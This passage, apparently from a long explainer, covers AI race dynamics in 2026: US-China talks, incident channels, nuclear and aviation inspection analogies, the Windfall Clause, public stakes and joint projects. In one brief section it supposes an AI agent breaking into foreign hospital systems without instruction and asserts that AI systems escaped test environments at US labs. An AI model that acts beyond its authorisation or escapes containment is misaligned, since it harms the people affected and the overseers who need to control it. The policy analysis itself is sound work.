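The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries Reuters' report of the speech, adds that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

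### What could an incident channel do?

If an AI agent made in China broke into the computers of American hospitals without being told to, Washington might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese government and retaliate. A quick call from Beijing could prevent that and help the hospitals respond. The example is fairly realistic, because AI systems have escaped from test environments at American labs this year.

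The call would have to be believable, however. A government that had ordered the attack would also say it was an accident, so Beijing would need to offer evidence, such as the agent's logs, which might reveal how the model works.

Confidential warnings work well in Ding's model because the rival doesn't see them, but here the rival's government receives the report. The incidents that most need reporting may also reveal the most about what a country's AI models can do, so governments may want to hide those incidents.

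Much about the channel is still undecided or unpublished. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for an alert, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

The convention on early notification of nuclear accidents is a more precise model. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. A country must report the time, place and nature of an accident if radioactive material is likely to cross a border and could affect safety in another state. Negotiators could write a similar rule for AI agents that break into foreign systems, and they wouldn't need to agree on how dangerous AI is in general.

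Even a well-designed channel between governments works only if both sides use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

### What happened in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

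BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a more concrete result. But BigGo is a news aggregator, and the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account or in Reuters' report of what Bessent said the next day. It is safer to read the phrase as a loose description of the talks than as the name of an agreement.

Bessent did announce one specific understanding between Trump and Xi, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the Reuters report on AsiaOne, 2026). This goes further than Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

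The understanding is also vaguer, because a human could be "involved" by studying each target for an hour or by approving a list of hundreds in a minute. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

The understanding restricts how armed forces use AI but does not limit how fast labs build it. Bessent told CNBC that it had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview he argued that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls that week.

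Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders who agree on a dialogue create "a channel rather than a process" unless their agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow up. The mid-December meeting of Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami could show whether agencies have started that work. A list of reportable incidents would be better evidence that they have than another statement about human control.

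### Has anyone agreed to a limit?

The closest thing to an international limit on frontier development is a set of promises by companies. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level.

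On paper, this is a promise to stop racing at the point where racing becomes most dangerous. But each company chooses that point for itself and can change it later, and nobody can penalise a company that continues past it. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that such commitments made little sense for one company while its competitors pressed on. A lab that expected its rivals to race would reason this way in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

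Governments have also written one binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in 2024. It protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't cover national defence or most research on systems that aren't yet available for use. A race to build more capable AI would take place in those two areas.

### How the nuclear inspectorate got its powers

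In May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors audit records, measure material and install seals and cameras. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

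The agency didn't start with most of these powers. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in 1953 as a way to share civilian nuclear technology, and it opened in 1957. At first it could inspect only projects it had supplied, or others whose governments asked for inspections. Its first inspection rules, in 1961, covered only small reactors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections spread because countries wanted reactors and fuel, and suppliers such as the United States made inspections a condition of sale. From 1970, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended inspections to all nuclear material in member countries without nuclear weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting. In response, governments agreed in 1997 on a protocol that gives inspectors access to more places at short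 notice, though each country decides whether to join it.

The agency therefore took 40 years to reach its present powers, and it gained them by offering reactors and fuel in exchange. Advanced chips could be offered in the same way, but the United States has so far withheld the best chips from China rather than offering them in return for inspections. Such an offer will become less valuable to China as its own chips improve.

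The five recognised nuclear powers can also choose which of their civilian sites inspectors may visit, while the strictest rules apply to all other countries. An AI inspectorate on the same pattern would inspect countries such as Brazil but not the United States and China, where the race is taking place.

AI training can also move too fast for monthly inspections. The IAEA bases its inspections on how much material a bomb needs and how long it takes to make one. For example, it counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity" and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. The closest AI equivalent of a significant quantity is a limit on training compute. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips could reach the MIRI draft treaty's limit for a single training run in about seven hours, so an AI inspectorate would need continuous monitoring from the beginning.

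Detecting a violation also doesn't ensure that anyone will stop it. In 1992, IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium didn't match their measurements. North Korea refused the special inspection that the agency requested, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions at the time. The country tested a bomb in 2006.

### Certifying countries instead of labs

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 report by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes a less intrusive system. It would work in four steps:

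1. An International AI Organization sets minimum standards for how countries regulate AI.
2. It checks whether each country has adopted the standards and enforces them on its own developers.
3. Members ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified country played a part in making them.
4. Members also stop exporting important inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.

The organisation would audit national regulators rather than certify individual companies or models. It would therefore need to see fewer of the labs' secrets, which should make governments more willing to let the auditors in.

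Unlike any existing AI body, this system would change the reward for being first. A lab in an uncertified country could still build the best model, but it would lose customers abroad and might struggle to buy chips. If that loss were large enough, it would turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice as long as the others cooperate too. The effect depends on what the standards cover. If they required only safety plans and audits, labs in certified countries could race one another as before.

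The system also leaves out military AI, as the report's title suggests. A government that wanted to be first to gain national power might accept the loss of trade.

### How aviation came to check its members

Trager and colleagues base their proposal partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries. ICAO sets safety standards for matters such as pilot licensing and aircraft maintenance, and countries must notify it if their own rules differ. It can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline. Its standards have force because countries must recognise each other's licences if these meet the minimum standards, but can keep the aircraft out if they don't.

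For half a century, ICAO didn't systematically check whether governments enforced its standards. The United States began assessing whether foreign regulators met them in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 people. Airlines from a country that fails the assessment can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, a restriction that applied to Mexico's airlines from 2021 to 2023. ICAO followed with voluntary audits in 1996 and compulsory ones in 1999.

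A single large market can therefore start a certification system before the world agrees on one. The EU could try this with AI, since it already has the power to keep a model off its market. This would be harder than in aviation, because an aircraft from a badly regulated country has to land where officials can see it. A European customs officer can't tell whether a company used an uncertified model to design a machine part, and anyone can download an open-weight model without crossing a border.

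Aviation regulators also agreed on what counted as failure, because everyone can recognise a crash. AI regulators don't yet agree on which models are dangerous or how to test them, so they would have trouble writing a standard that countries must meet.

The biggest difference is the role of the United States. As the largest aviation market, it pushed other countries to meet international standards, but it rejects global rules for AI, where it has the leading labs. If it refused to join the system, the certified countries would have to stop using American models or make an exception for them. An exception would mean that the system put no pressure on the leading labs.

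## Can the gains be shared so that winning matters less?

Labs have less reason to race if the loser also does well. Suppose two equally matched labs compete for profits worth 100, and each can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent by skipping some testing. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, skipping the tests raises a lab's expected profit by 10. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, the gain is only 2, because winning pays just 20 more than losing.

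Suppose skipping the tests also brings a 5 percent chance of a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. When the winner takes everything, skipping the tests still raises a lab's expected earnings from 50 to 0.95 × 60 = 57. With the 60–40 split, skipping them lowers its expected earnings from 50 to 0.95 × 52 = 49.4, so the lab does the tests.

Sharing can also backfire, in three ways:

- It weakens the motive to invest. A lab that could gain the same ten points by building a better product has less reason to build it.
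- It can attract competitors. A newcomer that replaced one of the labs and had a 10 percent chance of winning would expect 10 without sharing and 42 with it.
- The favourite may refuse to join. A lab with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 80 without sharing and 56 with it. It should agree only if sharing would prevent a disaster that it thinks is more than 30 percent likely.

### Why a flat tax doesn't slow a race

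If a government took half of each lab's earnings, a lab would gain half as much by skipping the tests, but it would also lose half as much in a disaster. Skipping the tests would raise its expected earnings from 25 to 28.5, the same 14 percent increase as before. Sharing slows a race only if it narrows the gap between winning and losing relative to what the labs stand to lose.

Gan's model of three labs shows how much sharing the gains could matter. In the baseline, the winner gets two-thirds of the labs' combined value and the other two get a sixth each. The other rows change only how that value is divided.

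| Winner's share of the labs' combined value | Compute spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 95% | 81% |
| 67% (baseline) | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 8.4% | 49% |
| 33% (no prize for winning) | 0.33% | 12% |

The winner could bring its share down to half by giving away two-thirds of the prize. But a 50 percent tax on every lab's whole value would leave the share at 67 percent, so by Gan's formula the labs would race exactly as before.

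These figures depend on Gan's assumptions about the danger and the strength of the contest. Empirical evidence is scarce. Han and colleagues' agenda for studying AI and society lists windfall-sharing among the policies researchers should model. The racing experiment with human volunteers gave the leader the whole prize, so it can't show how people would behave if they shared it.

### The Windfall Clause

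*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any enormous future profits. The share would rise with a company's profits relative to the world economy, much like income tax brackets.

| Part of annual profits, as a share of the world economy | Donation from that part |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
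| Above 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion. It owes 1 percent of the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion and 20 percent of anything above that. The total is $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit.

O'Keefe and colleagues mainly wanted to spread wealth and help people who lose their jobs to AI. Their brackets are probably too low to slow a race. In Gan's model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard (the sum of each month's risk) by at least 0.083. If the winner gave away a tenth of the prize, the required cut would fall only to 0.079.

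Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added larger pledges to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams give up safety to get ahead. In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.2 and enmity was 0.5, so the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. Suppose both teams also value a donated dollar at 80 cents. The paper's formulas then give these results:

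| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of disaster | Leader's average payoff | Follower's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 28% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| About 65% | 0% | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The leader gives away most of the prize and still does better, because it is much more likely to survive to collect the rest. In general, if enmity is *e*, the pledged share is τ and a donated dollar loses a fraction *c* of its value to the teams, the teams behave as if enmity were

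*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*c*).

If the teams place no value on the donation, *c* is 1 and enmity doesn't change, so the pledge has no more effect than a flat tax. The pledge makes the race safer only if the loser cares about the causes that receive the money, and a company interested only in its own profits might not.

But the teams don't have to be very generous. In the example above, some pledge would benefit the leader as long as it valued a donated dollar at 29 cents or more. Bova and colleagues also found that teams usually have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would take every precaution anyway. By joining, it would give up money without gaining any safety.

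No company wants to pay if its rivals won't. Bova and colleagues suggest a clause that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. This protects companies that sign early, but it also lets a single company, perhaps in another country, block the arrangement.

Enforcement would depend on contract law. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American law allows such pledges because courts judge a decision by what the directors knew when they made it. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which were reasonable pay at the time and later earned him more than $5.3 billion. In 2019, a pledge could look similarly cheap; they put its expected cost at $649 million for a company with a 1 percent chance of the $5 trillion profit. Labs' chances look much better now, so directors would find the same pledge harder to justify to shareholders.

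A company might also hide profits through accounting, or become too powerful for any court to make it pay. It could even abandon its promise to share profits long before then. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in its 2025 restructuring and gave shares to the non-profit instead.

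### Taxes and public stakes

A government can tax domestic companies whether or not they have agreed to share their profits. To narrow the gap between winning and losing, the tax would need a higher rate on exceptional profits. During the Second World War, the United States taxed companies' excess profits at up to 95 percent. But a national tax doesn't reach foreign labs, and its revenue usually stays in the country. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the Windfall Clause better at sharing gains between countries.

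Recent American proposals mostly involve public ownership. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has called for corporate taxes on AI earnings and a public wealth fund that would pay citizens part of the proceeds of AI growth. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a plan in which OpenAI would donate shares, while Anthropic stayed out. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (2026) puts the stake under discussion in July at 5 percent.

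Senator Bernie Sanders wants much more. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that his bill would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent, payable in shares, on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the resulting sovereign wealth fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year.

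Neither stake would slow a race through financial incentives alone, because each would take the same share of a company's value whether the company won or lost. A stake in OpenAI alone would also give the government a reason to want OpenAI to win, and could make the government a softer regulator. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance against regulation.

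The votes attached to the shares could matter more. Under the Sanders bill, a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares in all the large AI companies. An owner of half of every lab gains little when one lab takes business from another, and the commission would also represent people who would suffer in a disaster. It could therefore press all the labs to slow down together. But the president would nominate its members, and a president who wanted to win the race could choose people who agreed.

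Analysts quoted by The Center Square warned that the bill would handicap American companies and drive work abroad. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, also objects that AI companies are very different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds. Norway's fund, for example, gets its money from oil, and an oil field can't move to another country.

### Guaranteed access for other countries

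Countries without frontier labs may fear having to depend on those that have them. A leading country could promise them its best models, or compute to run them, if they agreed not to build frontier systems of their own. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses this kind of benefit sharing as a way to persuade more countries to sign a treaty.

The supplier can easily enforce such a deal by cutting off a country that breaks it, but the recipient has no similar protection. When the US government ordered Anthropic to take its newest models offline worldwide this year, foreign users could do nothing about it.

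A country would be harder to cut off from an AI model if it held the weights in its own data centres, but it could then copy the model, remove the safeguards or use it militarily. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) identifies this tension in its proposal for a "Frontier AI Collaborative" to spread access to advanced AI. The body would have to balance offering technology worth having against preventing dangerous systems from spreading.

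Offering other countries access to American models is probably most useful for discouraging new competitors. China already has models only months behind the American ones, so access would be worth less to it than to Brazil. Access also wouldn't give China an equal share of the military power that might come from winning.

### A joint project like CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets countries share machines that few could afford alone. Its members contribute roughly according to their national income, its founding convention rules out military work, and it publishes its results.

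*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that a "CERN for AI" could supply compute to researchers, build AI for purposes such as clean energy, or study how to control AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes the most ambitious version, a single international body with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban such development everywhere else.

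A joint project ends the race among its members only if they close their own frontier programmes. If they don't, the project becomes one more competitor, and in Gan's model that makes the others race harder. A joint project would also need far more money than CERN, whose annual budget is less than $2 billion. Four American companies plan to spend $650 billion on AI this year.

Member governments would have to enforce the ban on their own companies, and the project could deny its models to a country that didn't. That threat would be weak against the United States, which already has the leading labs.

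The main objection to the strongest form of sharing, a single joint project, is that it concentrates power. The project would have no competitors to expose its failures or to offer customers an alternative if they stopped trusting it, and whoever controlled it might control the most powerful technology in the world. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence could replace today's system of independent states with a hierarchy. A joint project could give the same power to a small group of officials.

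International membership offers some protection. Member countries could require a large majority for important decisions, divide control of the model weights and let outside auditors inspect the work. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues that people would see the project as more legitimate if its members were accountable democracies from every region. But limiting membership to democracies would exclude China and leave the race between the two strongest AI powers in place.

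A national project would have fewer of these protections. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended trying to reach AGI first through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless or insecure version could do more damage to national security than the current arrangement. A national project would end the race among American labs but might convince China that it had to start one too.

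A joint project limited to safety research avoids most of the power problem. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes one with substantial compute and access to leading labs' models. Such a project wouldn't share the prize, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes it easier for firms to slow down together. This version seems the best to try first because it could help even if the labs kept competing.

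### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's technology bargain

In return for members' restraint, Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to exchanging equipment, materials and knowledge for civilian use.

But the same reactors and skills can help a country build a bomb. In 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use both peacefully, then used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. India never joined the treaty, but countries that did join received similar technology.

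The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He found that countries receiving civilian nuclear aid were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have sought more aid, so the aid may not explain the whole difference.

Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). Nuclear power gives a country skills that would help it build weapons, but it also attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions, such as a halt in fuel deliveries.

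For AI, this favours benefits that the supplier can monitor and withdraw, such as access to a model that runs on the supplier's own computers. The nuclear bargain rewarded countries for staying out of the contest, but it did not reduce the advantage of having a bomb.

### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Every country benefits from the ozone layer, even if it does nothing to protect the layer, so each had a reason to let others pay.

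In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the treaty solved this problem by changing what countries gained by joining. Members stopped trading the controlled chemicals, and some products containing them, with countries that stayed out. From 1990, a fund also paid developing countries for the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

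An invented example shows how the two measures work together. Suppose ten countries trade with one another, but members don't trade with outsiders. Each country loses 4 by switching chemicals and 1 for every partner it can't trade with. If *m* of the other nine have joined, the tenth country loses *m* by staying out and 4 + (9 − *m*) by joining.

| Amount the fund pays towards the switch | Other members needed before joining pays |
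|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 |

Once enough countries have joined, the rest do better by joining too. The treaty also required 11 ratifications, from countries that together used at least two-thirds of the chemicals, before it took effect, so early members didn't have to act alone. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99 percent of the controlled chemicals.

The protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. American officials expected cuts to benefit the United States even if no other country made them, and chemical companies could sell substitutes. A lab that stops building more capable models has no obvious substitute to sell. The trade limits also worked because the largest economies supported them. Similar limits would be much weaker against the United States, which is home to the leading labs and the companies that design most of the best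 AI chips.

### What have companies and governments promised?

By December 2026, no leading lab had announced signing a Windfall Clause, and no government had made a binding promise to share the gains from frontier AI with its rivals. The table separates measures that could weaken the incentive to race from those that would only distribute the gains.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Could it weaken the incentive to race? |
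|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | In place | No, because the foundation gains if OpenAI wins |
| US government stake in OpenAI | Under discussion, with no agreed legal mechanism | Not through money |
| Sanders's wealth fund | A bill that is unlikely to pass | Only through the public's votes |
| Windfall Clause | A proposal | Yes, if losing labs value the donations |
| Guaranteed access in return for restraint | A proposal | Yes, mainly for countries that are behind |
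| Joint frontier project | A proposal | Yes, if members close their own programmes |

An organization can hold a large claim on future profits and still give people little money. In 2025, the OpenAI Foundation gave roughly $1 in grants for every $4,000 it held in shares and share rights. It held about $167 billion at the end of the year and gave about $41 million during it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

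In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified, and the charter doesn't guarantee OpenAI any share of the rival's profits.

Some labs already have a financial interest in a competitor's success. Court documents showed in 2025 that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic, so Google would recover a little of its loss if Anthropic won. If all the leading labs held large stakes in one another, they would come much closer to the 60–40 split. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because competitors that hold stakes in one another also have less reason to cut prices or improve their products.
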